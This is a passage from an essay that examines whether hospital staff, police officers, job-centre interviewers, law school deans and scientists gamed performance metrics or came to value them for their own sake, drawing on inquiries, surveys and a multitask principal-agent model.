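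Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, told the inquiry that staff regularly falsified waiting times to avoid breaching the four-hour target. A doctor there said that nurses faced threats of dismissal almost daily if they failed to get patients out in time. Staff seem to have gamed the target out of fear, since managers would hardly need to threaten nurses who already valued short stays.

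The inquiry is much less informative about the trust's managers. A board may put targets ahead of patients because it fears ministers, wants foundation status or sincerely believes that a hospital with good figures must be a good hospital. Francis wanted to know how a whole system had failed, and he warned against treating the removal of a few individuals as a cure. His conclusion that the trust concentrated on targets therefore describes its priorities, but doesn't show whether anyone there had come to value the targets for their own sake. The neglect also had other causes, including staff cuts to save money.

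### A test that hospitals have already begun

Hospitals could learn more about staff motives by changing the target than by conducting more interviews. In 2019, fourteen English trusts stopped reporting their four-hour figures to test alternatives, including the average time all patients spent in the department. Under an average, saving ten minutes at the end of the fourth hour counts the same as saving ten minutes in the second. Staff who had been gaming the old target, or simply obeying it, would no longer have a reason to rush a patient out at 3 hours 50 minutes.

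If departures at those trusts kept clustering just before four hours, staff were still responding to a limit that no longer applied. Researchers would still have to rule out habit and an expectation that the old target would return before concluding that staff had adopted the target as an end.

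## Did police officers adopt arrest counts and crime figures as ends?

Some English police managers kept chasing figures for years after the government abolished its targets. This is the closest thing to evidence that police came to value the figures as ends, but most of these managers still had practical reasons to chase them. Constables and sergeants usually describe the figures as something their superiors want, and many resent having to produce them. The officers who faked breath tests in Ireland, Australia and New Zealand plainly didn't value testing drivers.

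### Counts of activity and counts of crime

Police forces count activity, such as stops, arrests, solved cases and breath tests, and recorded crimes, such as burglaries and robberies. Managers usually want the activity counts to rise and the crime counts to fall. Officers can move either kind of count by doing useful work, by choosing the tasks that change it most easily, or by altering the records.

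| | Raising a count of activity | Lowering a count of crime |
|---|---|---|
| Useful work | Arresting a burglar after a long investigation | Preventing burglaries |
| Easy cases | Arresting people who carry a little cannabis | Concentrating on the crimes that managers count and neglecting the rest |
| Changing the record | Entering a breath test that never took place | Filing a burglary as a theft, or not filing it |

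Real cases can be harder to classify. In *The use of targets in policing*, a review for the Home Secretary, Curtis (2015) quotes a sergeant who had a stop-search target and searched shoplifters before arresting them. The searches were recorded accurately, but the sergeant made them only to raise the count.

Sincere adoption would also look different for arrest counts and crime figures. An officer who values arrests for their own sake wants to arrest people. An officer who says he wants less crime might want fewer burglaries, which is close to the purpose of policing, or only fewer recorded burglaries. If he records a burglary as a theft, he can hardly believe that he has prevented a burglary. Recorded crime sometimes rises because the police are doing well, since victims who trust them report more.

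### Detectives and confessions

In the early 1960s, the American sociologist Jerome Skolnick accompanied police officers at work in a Californian city that he called Westville. His book *Justice Without Trial* (1966) describes how much burglary detectives there cared about their clearance rate:

clearance rate = crimes the police count as solved ÷ crimes the police record.

Police could count a burglary as solved without a conviction, for instance if a suspect admitted to it. Suppose detectives record 100 burglaries and solve 20, a rate of 20%. If a burglar they have caught admits to 15 of the unsolved ones, the rate rises to 35%. If they instead leave 20 unsolved burglaries unrecorded, the rate rises to 25%, because they have solved 20 of 80.

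Skolnick found that detectives offered leniency in return for confessions. A man who had committed dozens of burglaries had more to confess than a man who had committed two, so he could end up with the lighter treatment, even though the law sets heavier penalties for more crimes.

Superiors judged the detectives by their clearance rates, so gaming adequately explains the bargains. But a detective could also have thought he was solving crimes, since he does learn from a true confession who broke into the house. Skolnick saw police officers as craftsmen who took pride in their skill, and a detective with that pride might enjoy closing a file whatever his superiors thought. Skolnick's fieldwork can't separate these motives because it didn't include a period when nobody checked the rate.

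False confessions are more revealing, because an officer who knows that a confession is false can't believe he has caught the culprit. He wants the clearance itself, or what it brings him. Curtis mentions officers in Greater Manchester who persuaded criminals to admit to crimes they had not committed.

### CompStat and the New York surveys

The New York Police Department introduced CompStat in 1994. At regular meetings, senior officers use computer maps and the latest figures to question each precinct commander about local crime. They concentrate on index crimes, the serious offences that make up the official crime rate. Many other departments copied the system.

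In 2008, John Eterno, a criminologist and retired New York police captain, and his colleague Eli Silverman asked retired officers ranked captain or above whether they had felt pressure to lower their crime rates and whether that pressure had made the statistics less accurate. The commanders reported much more pressure to reduce index crime in the CompStat years than before, and less pressure to keep the statistics honest (Eterno and Silverman, 2010, *NYPD's Compstat*). According to their summary in *Our Most Recent Comments*, over half of the commanders who knew of any manipulation thought it was unethical.

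Grand larceny, an index crime, required the stolen goods to be worth more than $1,000. The New York Times reported accounts of officers finding lower values for the goods to bring thefts under that threshold, and of precinct commanders or their aides going to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints.

A commander who calls this unethical knows that a low crime figure doesn't necessarily mean a safe precinct. But commanders were often describing what other people did, and those people may have seen it differently. An officer who looked up the price of a stolen camera, for example, could have told himself that he was correcting an exaggeration.

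A second survey, reported in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014), covered retired officers of all ranks. The researchers emailed 4,069 officers in 2012, received 1,962 replies and analysed 1,770. Misuse of CompStat and pressure from management were the main explanations for manipulation, while an officer's rank, sex, race, education and marital status made no difference. The researchers take this as support for Campbell's law. It also fits gaming better than personal attachment to the numbers, which one would expect to vary between officers. But a department that had taught all its officers to value the numbers for their own sake could have produced the same pattern.

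The sample came from a voluntary register of retired officers, and fewer than half of those emailed replied. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, and some were recalling events from decades earlier. But retired officers had less to fear from speaking out, and other evidence supported their accounts. Officer Adrian Schoolcraft secretly recorded supervisors telling whole shifts not to take a robbery report unless the victim would come back to the station, and the department's investigation later confirmed his allegations. Officers could have followed that instruction without caring about the robbery figure.

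Eterno and colleagues also cite hospital records, which show that visits to the city's emergency rooms for assault rose 90%, from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial fall in assaults. Changes in how hospitals classified injuries could explain part of the difference, but such a large rise is hard to reconcile with the police figures.

ABC7 reported that the police commissioner, Raymond Kelly, dismissed the first survey as old news when the researchers presented it. The mayor was also unimpressed. City Journal, a conservative magazine, accused Eterno and Silverman of portraying the city's fall in crime as an illusion.

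Crime could have fallen a great deal even if the police were hiding some of it. The department reported a fall of about 80% in index crime since 1990. Suppose it recorded every crime in 1990 but was leaving out one in five by the end. For every 100 crimes in 1990, there would then be 20 recorded crimes and 25 actual ones, a true fall of 75%. The criminologist Franklin Zimring compared police figures with health department counts of killings and insurance claims for stolen cars, and concluded in 2011 that most of the decline was real. Precinct commanders could have done much useful policing and still understated the crime figures before a meeting.

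### The target for offences brought to justice

In the mid-2000s, the British government wanted the police and courts to bring 1.25 million offences to justice a year by 2007–08. The Home Office told police forces to produce more "sanction detections", which are crimes that end in a charge, a caution, a fixed penalty or a formal admission of further offences. A caution for shoplifting counted as much as a murder conviction. According to Curtis, the police responded by putting more effort into minor crimes and less into complex ones.

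Children were an easy source of detections. An officer might once have told off two boys for fighting in a playground and sent them home, but a formal reprimand counted towards the target. In England and Wales, the number of children entering the youth justice system for the first time rose from about 88,000 in 2003–04 to about 111,000 in 2006–07. In 2008, the government replaced the target with one that focused on serious offences. By 2009–10, the number had fallen to about 60,000.

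Officers who valued detections for their own sake would have kept reprimanding children, so the speed of the fall suggests that few did. It doesn't show that officers had been gaming the target, because those who were simply following orders would have stopped just as quickly. The government had also announced that it wanted a fifth fewer children to enter the system by 2020, which gave managers a reason to discourage reprimands.

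### Crimes missing from English records

By 2014, Parliament and the police inspectorate had concluded that English and Welsh forces were failing to record a large share of crime, though they disagreed somewhat about why.

A whistleblower in the Metropolitan Police prompted the parliamentary inquiry. The researcher Rodger Patrick told the Public Administration Committee about "cuffing", in which officers make crimes disappear like a magician hiding a card up his sleeve. The simplest way is to disbelieve the victim and record nothing. According to UK Parliament's *Why we can't rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014), the committee put much of the blame on numerical targets and said the resulting attitudes had become ingrained, even among senior leaders. The committee also thought that officers faced a conflict between hitting targets and the core values of policing, and officers who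 feel that conflict still know what purpose the targets were meant to serve.

For *Crime Recording Making the Victim Count* (2014), the police inspectorate, HMIC, audited 43 forces by listening to calls and reading incident logs. Police had recorded 81% of the 6,880 crimes in the national sample that should have been recorded, give or take two percentage points, which implied that more than 800,000 reported crimes a year were going unrecorded. Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 crimes that officers had cancelled and found that 664, including over 200 rapes, should have stayed on record.

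HMIC wrote that in some forces "chasing targets as ends in themselves" had distorted decisions about recording crime. The evidence for this was mainly forces' admissions about past pressure, although the phrase sounds as if officers had sincerely come to see the targets as goals. Inspectors looked for proof of deliberate manipulation and found relatively little. They wrote to 20 of the parliamentary witnesses who seemed to have direct evidence. Two responded, and neither could substantiate his claims.

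In a separate survey, about a fifth of the staff who made recording decisions said they had felt pressure in the previous six months not to record a crime, most often from supervisors. The respondents chose to take part, so the true share could be quite different. In one force, an assistant chief constable emailed all staff to say that burglary and robbery figures were too high and that staff should investigate reports before recording them. Some staff followed this order, which they took to mean that they needed to record only what was strictly necessary.

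HMIC attributed about half of the unrecorded crimes to poor supervision, 21% to ignorance of the rules and over a quarter to the police or the victim losing touch or giving up. Poor supervision is a better explanation for why nobody corrected a mistake than for why an officer made it, so this breakdown does not rule out pressure, laziness or both.

Forces recorded 89% of burglaries but only 67% of violent crimes. Managers had long watched burglary figures especially closely, so if officers had mainly been trying to improve the figures managers watched, they would probably have left out more burglaries. Violent crimes may be easier to leave out, because an officer can more easily convince himself that a fight wasn't an assault than that a broken window wasn't a break-in. Still, the difference is evidence that targets don't fully explain the under-recording.

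In NPCC's *Police will work to ensure that the reporting and recording of crime* (2014), Chief Constable Jeff Farrar, who spoke for the police on crime recording, listed the target culture among the causes of inaccurate figures, but also officers' use of professional judgement in the interests of victims. Curtis heard something similar from officers who, out of concern for the people involved, avoided recording trivial offences because they thought a record would oblige them to take formal action.

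### What happened after the targets ended

Theresa May, then Home Secretary, abolished the last national police targets in 2010. This was a poor test of whether officers would keep pursuing the figures without a reward, because much of the reward survived.

Crime recording didn't improve as soon as national targets ended. HMIC compared police records with a national survey that asks people which crimes they have suffered and reported. The police had recorded more than 90% of comparable crimes in 2004, when auditors were checking their work. The audits ended in 2007, and the share fell to around 70% by 2012–13, more than two years after the last national targets had ended. It rose to about 81% the following year, as Parliament and the inspectorate took an interest. Scrutiny seems to have affected recording at least as much as ministers' targets did.

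Curtis, a chief superintendent who led the Police Superintendents' Association, examined how police forces were using targets in 2015. She had publicly criticised targets before her appointment. All 43 forces answered her written questions, her team visited 13 of them, and 6,119 officers and staff completed an online survey. Two thirds of those surveyed said their force still used numerical targets. But people unhappy with targets were more likely to take part, and over half of those who named their force came from four forces, so Curtis rightly warns against treating the figure as representative.

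The forces' own accounts were milder. Most had dropped numerical targets for crime, with a few exceptions such as London, where the mayor's office wanted a 20% cut in key neighbourhood crimes. Many had kept targets for answering calls and reaching emergencies. Some lower-ranking supervisors were setting their own targets. One constable wrote that when senior officers forbade targets for arrests and searches, local managers "start inventing their own".

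Of all the people in policing, those supervisors seem the most likely to have sincerely adopted the numbers as ends, because they pursued figures that nobody above them had officially asked for, in some cases against instructions. But there are several other explanations, and Curtis's evidence supports most of them.

**Police still faced pressure over their figures.** Since 2012, the public has elected police and crime commissioners, who can remove a chief constable. A BBC analysis that Curtis cites found that 18 of the 41 commissioners used a total of 178 targets in 2013. Inspectors compared forces in league tables, and May herself kept telling the police to cut crime. Policy@Manchester (2015) counted 7 objectives for the Home Office in 2010 and an average of 45 in its plans for 2013–15. Not all of these concerned the police, since the department also handles immigration, but the increase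 suggests that the government was still interested in targets.

Senior leaders acknowledged to Curtis that forces had in the past promoted people for hitting targets. So an inspector who hoped to become a chief inspector had good reason to keep his figures up until he saw colleagues promoted for something else.

Curtis found widespread confusion about national targets for response times. Many forces still used the old limits of 15 minutes for the most urgent calls and 60 minutes for the next grade, which May had scrapped in 2010. Some of these forces evidently thought the limits were still mandatory.

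Several police forces said that some supervisors lacked the skills or confidence to judge work without numbers. When Curtis's team asked supervisors who had welcomed the end of targets how they recognised a good officer, a common answer was "you just know". A sergeant who can't explain his judgment better than that may go back to counting arrests because he needs something to say at an appraisal, and he would probably be as happy with a different number.

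**Officers expected targets to return.** Kent Police, which made one of the more thorough attempts at change, decided it first had to convince staff that the change was permanent. Their doubts would have been reasonable, since Crest Advisory, a policing consultancy, later discussed ministers' plans to set crime targets again.

Two remarks in the review suggest that some officers had come to treat the targets as ends. In one, a force reported that when its targets disappeared overnight, many people were confused about "what they were working towards". If they had kept public safety in mind, they might have felt freer instead. But they could equally have meant that they no longer knew what their bosses would judge them on.

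The other remark came from a chief inspector, who told the review that he chased figures and "as long as numbers go in the right direction I don't care". He added that if public confidence and satisfaction mattered, they would be at the front of the performance report instead of the back. He was inferring his superiors' priorities from the order of the pages, though his first comment alone sounds as if he had adopted the metric completely. Some participants in the laboratory experiments may have made a similar inference from the measures they received.

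If anyone came to care about the figures themselves, it was probably managers. Chief inspectors mostly saw burglary figures rather than the victims constables met, and many had been promoted because their figures looked good. Some managers disliked targets as much as their staff did, though. One constable wrote, "Targets make me resent the work I do," and a superintendent described pushing staff to reclassify crimes because of targets that were impossible to meet. To find out whether any managers had changed what they wanted, a researcher would need to find a force where the chief constable, the commissioner and the promotion board had all stopped rewarding figures, then look for supervisors who still kept a private tally.

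### Invented breath tests

Random breath tests deter people from driving drunk because any driver might have to take one. Police officers in at least three countries have recorded tests they never carried out, which deter nobody.

- **Ireland:** Between 2009 and 2017, the Irish police, the Garda Síochána, recorded about 3.5 million roadside tests, but the counters on their testing devices showed only about 2 million. The force's own review found no single cause for the difference and blamed poor supervision and record-keeping as well as invention.
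- **Victoria, Australia:** In 2018, the state's police admitted that officers had faked about 258,000 tests out of 17.7 million over five and a half years. Some had covered the device's air hole with a finger or blown into the straw themselves.
- **New Zealand:** In October 2025, the police said that about 120 officers were under investigation over some 30,000 tests that they appeared to have recorded falsely or by mistake.

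The officers who invented driver tests did not value testing drivers, or they would have carried out the tests. Nothing else in policing rules out this form of sincere adoption as firmly. The faking does not show whether an officer valued the recorded total. He might have liked seeing a high number beside his name, wanted praise for it, or just wanted his sergeant to stop asking.

Russell Barrett, an assistant commissioner in Victoria, thought officers had faked tests mainly to hide or highlight their productivity. An officer hiding a lazy shift should stop faking once he reaches the number his sergeant expects, while one who wants to impress, or who values a high total for its own sake, has a reason to continue. The devices logged each test, so investigators could in principle check whether each officer stopped at the expected number.

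The size of the discrepancies fits fairly well with the idea that officers wanted to be left alone. An officer who only wants to satisfy his sergeant will fake less when faking is almost as tedious as testing. In Ireland, where an officer could type in a total for a whole checkpoint, about 42% of recorded tests had no match on a device. In Victoria, where an officer had to operate the device for each fake test, the comparable figure was about 1.5%. However, not all of the unmatched Irish tests were invented, and the two forces differed in many other ways.

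He may even have been serving what he saw as the purpose of his job. If he thought that random tests on an empty country road were a waste of time, blowing into the straw a few times himself would free him to look for dangerous drivers. That is still gaming, and it gives the public a false picture of how much testing the police do, but it is very different from treating the metric as the goal.

### The dispute in Washington, DC

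Crime figures in Washington became a national political issue in 2025. The city's police union alleged that supervisors routinely told officers to record serious crimes as lesser offences, and the department had put a district commander on leave while it investigated whether he had altered figures. In August, President Trump took temporary control of the city's police and accused the city of publishing false crime numbers to create an illusion of safety.

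Mayor Muriel Bowser denied that there was a widespread problem. Police Chief Pamela Smith, who announced her resignation that December, said she would never compromise her integrity for crime numbers.

Two sets of findings appeared in the same month. Jeanine Pirro, the federal prosecutor for the city, said her office had reviewed nearly 6,000 police reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. Her office concluded that officers had misclassified a significant number of crimes, which made crime look lower than it was, but that the evidence did not justify criminal charges. The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee published an interim report, based on interviews with eight police commanders, that accused Smith of pressing them for low figures and humiliating or punishing those who brought her high ones.

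Trump had appointed Pirro, and his party ran the committee, so both had a political interest in finding fault with the city's figures. Even on their account, police could have misclassified robberies without valuing a low crime rate for its own sake, since the commanders said they were afraid to disappoint the chief.

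## What happened in job centres, law schools and research laboratories?

Hospital managers and police commanders often chased figures because a bad one could get them fired or humiliated in front of the chief. Employment interviewers, law school deans and life scientists have also organised their work around numbers, although nobody paid them a bonus for each extra point. Interviewers' ratings from their supervisors, deans' jobs and young scientists' whole careers depended on the numbers. A metric can evidently take over people's decisions without incentive pay. It is less certain that any of these people came to want the metric for its own sake. The best candidates are the scientists, who had the most to lose.

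### Interviewers who hid vacancies

*The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955) describes staff at a public employment agency in an American city, whom the sociologist Peter Blau observed in the late 1940s. The interviewers referred unemployed clients to employers with vacancies. At first the agency counted only how many interviews each interviewer held, which gave them a reason to send clients away quickly instead of searching for a suitable job. Managers then introduced a fuller set of statistics, including the number of clients referred, the number of placements (clients hired) and the share of referrals that ended in a placement.

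Interviewers soon found ways round these too. Some clients had been laid off for only a few days and were about to return to their old jobs. An interviewer would confirm this with the employer, write the job up as a vacancy, refer the client to it and claim a placement. If she had made 5 placements from 10 referrals, one such client raised her placement rate from 50% to 55% (6 out of 11) without making the client any better off. Blau concluded that the statistics led interviewers to think of raising the figures as their main goal, sometimes at the expense of the agency's purpose.

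Blau's comparison of two sections of the agency points towards fear as the motive, although the account above sounds like sincere adoption. Interviewers hid vacancies from one another in the section where the supervisor relied heavily on the statistics to rate his staff. Where the supervisor gave the statistics less weight, interviewers shared their vacancies and snubbed anyone who didn't. An interviewer who valued her own placement figure for itself would have had the same reason to hoard vacancies in either section.

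The interviewers in the cooperative section had trained together and saw themselves as professionals who helped people find suitable jobs, while those in the competitive section concentrated on their own output. The cooperative section filled a larger share of its vacancies. Within the competitive section, though, the most competitive interviewers had the best figures, so a manager who read only the individual records would have praised the people who were holding the section back.

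Blau had only about a dozen interviewers to compare, and those in the cooperative section also had more secure jobs, which he thought mattered a good deal. Merton had blamed officials' rigidity on excessive devotion to the rules, but Blau blamed insecurity. If Blau was right, many employees who seem devoted to a number would become less rigid about it once they felt secure.

### Deans who hated their rankings

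U.S. News & World Report has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. It pays them nothing, but applicants, donors and employers read the list. For *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder drew on more than 200 interviews with deans, other staff and students. According to Nguyen's summary, they found that a school with a distinctive mission, such as serving a poor community nearby, usually dropped in the rankings and then lost applicants and donations, and that most schools gave up such missions.

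One dean in the book compared the rankings to a "cockroach infestation". Espeland and Sauder said in an interview quoted in Above the Law's *The Real Reason Law School Deans Want Al-Qaeda to Attack U.S. News* (2016) that many deans also feared for their jobs, with good reason, because a number of deans and administrators had lost theirs over the rankings.

Even people who despised the rankings came to think in their terms. Administrators said they asked how almost any proposal would affect the school's rank. Some people who thought the formula was absurd were still proud when their school rose and miserable when it fell. Espeland and Sauder regard this as internalisation, meaning that the rankings changed how staff saw their school as well as what they did.

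A dean's pride in her school's ranking is better evidence that she treats it as a goal in itself than her constantly asking about it. A dean who may be sacked over the rankings has to consider them in every decision, but her job doesn't require her to feel proud of a number she thinks is meaningless. Ryan and Deci would probably call this pride introjection, since she judges herself by a standard she doesn't accept. She may, though, simply be relieved, or enjoy the congratulations of people who do believe in the rankings.

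In November 2022, Yale Law School, which had come first in every annual U.S. News ranking, announced that it would stop giving the magazine its data. Harvard followed the same day, and dozens of other schools did so later. U.S. News went on ranking the schools from public information, so a dean who valued first place for its own sake risked little by withdrawing. The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence that deans had never valued the rankings in this way.

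Nguyen accepts that the schools may only have been responding to incentives, and he thinks the applicants are the clearer case of value capture. The AAUP's *How Law School Rankings Change Legal Education*, a review by a law professor, notes that the rankings left out teaching quality, first-year class size and tuition, which students had named among the most important influences on their choice. An applicant who says these things matter and then picks the highest-ranked school that will take her seems to have had her values captured by the ranking in practice, even though nobody employs her or sets her a target. But law firms also look at the rankings, so she may be choosing sensibly for her career.

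### What a paper in a famous journal is worth

Life scientists often judge journals by their impact factor. For 2014, for example, a journal's impact factor is

citations in 2014 to what it published in 2012 and 2013 ÷ citable articles it published in 2012 and 2013.

The impact factor is an average, so a few highly cited articles can raise it a lot. If nine articles receive one citation each and a tenth receives 91, the average is 10. It is therefore a poor guide to any single paper.

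*Accounting for Impact?* (Rushforth and de Rijcke, 2015) describes how research groups at two Dutch university medical centres used the journal impact factor. The head of a surgical oncology laboratory had once required his doctoral students to publish four papers. Many wanted to be surgeons rather than scientists, and they wrote minor papers to get the requirement out of the way. He replaced it with 15 "impact points", which a student could earn with one paper in a journal whose impact factor was 15. When he explained the change, he talked about quality and impact factor as though they were the same thing. He also used a project's likely impact factor to decide whether to pay for more experiments or to publish the student's existing results in a lesser journal.

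His habit of speech suggests surrogation, but he also had a practical reason for it. He believed nobody would give a grant to someone with four papers in journals with an impact factor of 1. It would be useful to know how he felt about an excellent paper in an obscure journal.

Other staff at the same centres were less impressed by impact factors. Technicians were the most dismissive. The first and last authors on a paper get most of the credit in this field, and technicians are seldom either. This fits the idea that people believe in a metric when they gain from it, but the medical statisticians are a partial exception. They had something to gain, since they competed for national grants against laboratory scientists with several papers in *Science*, and usually lost. They still treated the impact factor with some irony, because most had trained as mathematicians and knew its flaws. When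 they helped hospital doctors with a study, they tried high-impact journals first, as the doctors wished. One statistician used the impact factor all the time, though he seems to have had no faith in it. He explained that if a journal rejected the paper, they would "slide down the impact factors until we find a venue".

Rewards alone, then, don't make people believe in a metric, and knowing how it is calculated may offer some protection. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from so few groups. The statisticians also depended less on famous journals than the laboratory scientists did, because they could aim their own research at journals that other statisticians read.

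### When curiosity becomes the means

The strongest sign of a change in what people want comes from Austria. In *Unsustainable Growth, Hyper-Competition, and Worth in Life Science Research*, Fochler, Felt and Müller (2016) report interviews from 2007 to 2009 with 16 doctoral students and 16 postdocs, researchers who have finished a doctorate but have no permanent post. Each interview lasted up to two and a half hours.

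The doctoral students might consider a project worth doing because it was fascinating, could help to cure a disease or would teach them new methods. Some had deliberately chosen risky projects that might never produce a paper. The students described a good research group as a kind of family, in which people helped one another and the leader kept a safer project in reserve for any student whose experiments failed.

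The postdocs judged nearly everything by whether it would bring them publications, grants and citations. One explained that working with genetically altered mice was a gamble because getting the mouse takes two years and a university contract lasted four, even though a researcher can learn as much from the mice in two months as from cell cultures in five years. Another said that asking for help eventually leads to the question of whose name will go on the paper. A third was thinking of leaving his group if his project didn't produce results, and apologised, saying "it is kind of business".

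Postdocs were also more inclined than doctoral students to treat curiosity as a means of producing papers, rather than as the purpose papers are supposed to serve. The doctoral students saw fascination with a subject as a reason to study it, while the postdocs more often described it as something they needed to get through the long hours that the competition required.

A postdoc who publishes so that she can stay in science may still care most about the science, which she can't do without a job. Austrian universities rarely assessed individual researchers formally, but the people who hired group leaders looked closely at publications. The postdocs knew this, and few could imagine any other way of choosing between candidates.

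Fochler and colleagues also did not follow the same people over time. Many of the doctoral students disliked what they had seen of the competition and planned to leave research, so the postdocs may have been those who minded it least. A better test would follow scientists until they have permanent posts and all the grants they need. If a professor in that position still dropped a fascinating project because it would end up in a modest journal, the decision would be much harder to explain by ambition.

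In *Thinking with indicators* (2017), Ruth Müller and Sarah de Rijcke brought together three research projects from Austria and the Netherlands. They found that scientists thought about indicators when they planned a project, organised the work and decided that it was finished. Scientists paid less attention to originality and usefulness to society, or redefined them in terms of the indicators. Redefinition is more worrying, because a scientist who has come to think that original work is whatever the best journals accept can no longer notice when the journals get it wrong. Müller and de Rijcke each co-wrote one of the two more detailed studies, so their paper does not independently confirm those studies.

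### Jerry Muller's metric fixation

Researchers who study interviewers, deans and postdocs are looking at people on the receiving end of metrics. The historian Jerry Muller is more concerned with the people who impose them. In *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), he describes a "metric fixation" that has spread through schools, hospitals, police forces and other public services. It consists of three beliefs:

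1. Organisations can and should replace judgement based on experience with standardised numbers.
2. Publishing those numbers ensures that institutions do what they are for.
3. The best way to motivate staff is to attach rewards and penalties to their numbers, in money or in reputation.

What makes this a fixation, for Muller, is that people hold on to the beliefs when the results are bad.

A minister can hold all three beliefs without being attached to any particular number. He will happily swap the four-hour figure for a better one, while a nurse who has come to value it for itself will be sorry to see it go. The minister may be mistaken about measurement in general, whereas the nurse's mistake concerns a single metric she has worked with for years.

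Metric fixation and treating a metric as the goal itself don't have to occur together. A manager with metric fixation may have staff who are cynical about the metrics. His third belief more or less assumes this, since staff who already cared about good figures would not need to be paid to produce them. The Dutch laboratory head may have had both. He imposed impact points on his students and seems to have judged his own projects in much the same way.

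The main weakness of Muller's argument is how he chose his evidence. Most of his examples are cases in which metrics did harm. These cases can't show how often metrics do harm or what would have happened without them, and someone could compile just as many cases in which professional judgement failed without metrics.

Too many babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The surgeons were experienced and believed that their results would improve. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, became worried and began to collect figures. A public inquiry concluded in 2001 that between 1991 and 1995 some 30 to 35 more children under the age of one had died there than would have died at a typical English unit. Stafford Hospital is partly an example of statistics helping to expose a problem, because its unusually high death rates helped to bring in the regulator.

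Muller accepts that measurement can do good. He praises doctors who use figures to find and correct their own mistakes, as intensive care units in Michigan did when they cut infections from catheters. He objects mainly to attaching rewards, penalties and publicity to the figures. The evidence on the four-hour target fits this view poorly, because the target carried heavy penalties and probably saved lives.

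Heart surgery in New York shows how hard such a dispute can be to settle. In the early 1990s, the state began publishing hospitals' death rates after bypass operations. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that the death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were, had fallen 41% in three years. In 2003, David Dranove and colleagues looked at all elderly patients with heart attacks, including those who never had an operation. They concluded that publication had led surgeons and hospitals in New York and Pennsylvania to avoid very sick patients, whose health suffered as a result. Both findings can be right, because a surgeon's published death rate doesn't include patients the surgeon turned away.

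## Is sincere adoption worse than gaming, and what reduces each?

Sincere adoption is usually better than gaming when a metric tracks its purpose well, and worse when it doesn't. An employee who sincerely adopts a good metric does useful work even when no one is checking. If the metric is poor, the employee does harm that is hard to notice, and continues after the reward ends, when most gamers would stop.

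In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her geography pupils answers to the state's test of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions her as an example of how testing can distort teaching. A hypothetical colleague who sincerely believed that the test covered everything worth learning would never leak an answer, because a false score wouldn't show what her pupils knew. She would instead give up essays and class discussion to drill the tested skills all year. The real teacher's cheating spoiled some test results, but the colleague's pupils would miss a year of writing and argument, and their honest results would make her look like an excellent teacher.

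### Records, detection and unwatched work

Gamers do more damage to records than sincere adopters do, because a nurse who wants short stays for their own sake gains nothing from recording a false departure time. A false time misleads the manager who decides how many nurses to schedule at night and the researcher who later studies whether the target saved lives. But many gamers, such as the technicians who pick easy tickets, never falsify anything.

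False entries are also the easiest distortion to catch, as the counters on Irish breath-testing devices showed. No such device would detect the change made by the teacher who dropped essays. Someone would have to watch her lessons and judge them, and schools rely on test scores partly to avoid that work.

Employees who game a metric at least know where it goes wrong. Retired New York police commanders could tell researchers about manipulated crime figures, and a manager who promises not to punish anyone may hear similar accounts from his own staff. Employees who sincerely believe in the metric have no such accounts to give, because they aren't knowingly manipulating anything.

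An employer can also control employees who game a metric by changing their pay, but this has much less effect on someone who wants the figure for itself. That indifference to pay is useful when nobody is checking. In the Taiwanese hospital where staff washed their hands less often when no known auditor was watching, a nurse who cared about clean hands for their own sake would have washed just as often unwatched, and her patients would have been safer.

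An organisation can have both sincere adoption and gaming at once. *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* (UNSW BusinessThink) and *Making your numbers* (Voyles, 2023) both give the American bank Wells Fargo as an example of surrogation. The bank treated the number of accounts per customer as a sign of loyalty, and its staff opened as many as 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission. The staff could hardly have believed that these accounts showed loyalty, so they were gaming the metric. Their executives may have surrogated, though, and each false account would have strengthened their belief that customers were loyal.

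### A ten-hour shift

Holmström and Milgrom wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure output and their staff would respond to a bonus. They pointed out that most jobs consist of several tasks that compete for the same person's attention. A bonus for one task makes people work harder, but it also draws them away from the others. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the smaller the bonus should be, and in some jobs it is best to pay no bonus.

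Suppose a help-desk technician works a ten-hour shift. He spends *a* hours on easy tickets, which his manager counts, and *b* hours on difficult faults, which she can't measure. The value of his shift to the people with broken computers is

value = √a + √b.

Because of the square roots, each extra hour on one kind of work adds less than the hour before. If he splits the ten-hour shift evenly, the value is √5 + √5, or about 4.47, compared with √10, or about 3.16, if he spends it all on easy tickets, which is 29% less.

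If he finds both kinds of work equally tiring and cares only about money, even a tiny bonus for easy tickets will make him spend all ten hours on them. On a fixed salary he has no reason to prefer either kind, so he may as well divide the shift as his manager asks. She therefore gets more from him without the bonus, as long as he still works a full shift.

Without a bonus, the technician might work fewer hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a limit, and will do that much for a fixed wage. If the technician works T hours and splits them evenly, the value is √(2T), so five hours of balanced work are worth as much as ten hours of easy tickets. If he would work less than five hours without a bonus, his manager may be better off paying one, depending on what it costs her.

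Their own proof uses a harsher example, a contractor remodelling a house. The owner can easily measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, his attention to detail or the quality of his advice. They assume that the job is worth nothing to her if he neglects these things completely, and that he cares how long he works but not how he divides his time. Any bonus for punctuality then makes him focus only on speed, and the job is worthless to her. Penalizing him for finishing on time would be no better, because he would stop trying to do so. Her best option is to pay a fixed fee and tell him what she wants.

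Once the manager sees her mistake and ends the bonus, the result depends on the technician's motives. The table compares two technicians. One cares about the service as well as the money, and the bonus for an hour of easy tickets matters as much to him as one unit of value. The other cares only about how many tickets he closes.

| | Hours on easy tickets, with bonus | Value, with bonus | Hours on easy tickets, after bonus | Value, after bonus |
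|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the service and the money | 9.8 | 3.56 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Values the ticket count itself | 10 | 3.16 | 10 | 3.16 |

While the bonus lasts, an observer could barely tell the two technicians apart, since the first spends only about eleven minutes a shift on difficult faults. When the bonus ends, the first goes back to splitting his time evenly, but the second keeps working as he did. His manager can't change this by removing the bonus, because it is already gone.

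### When managers find a better metric

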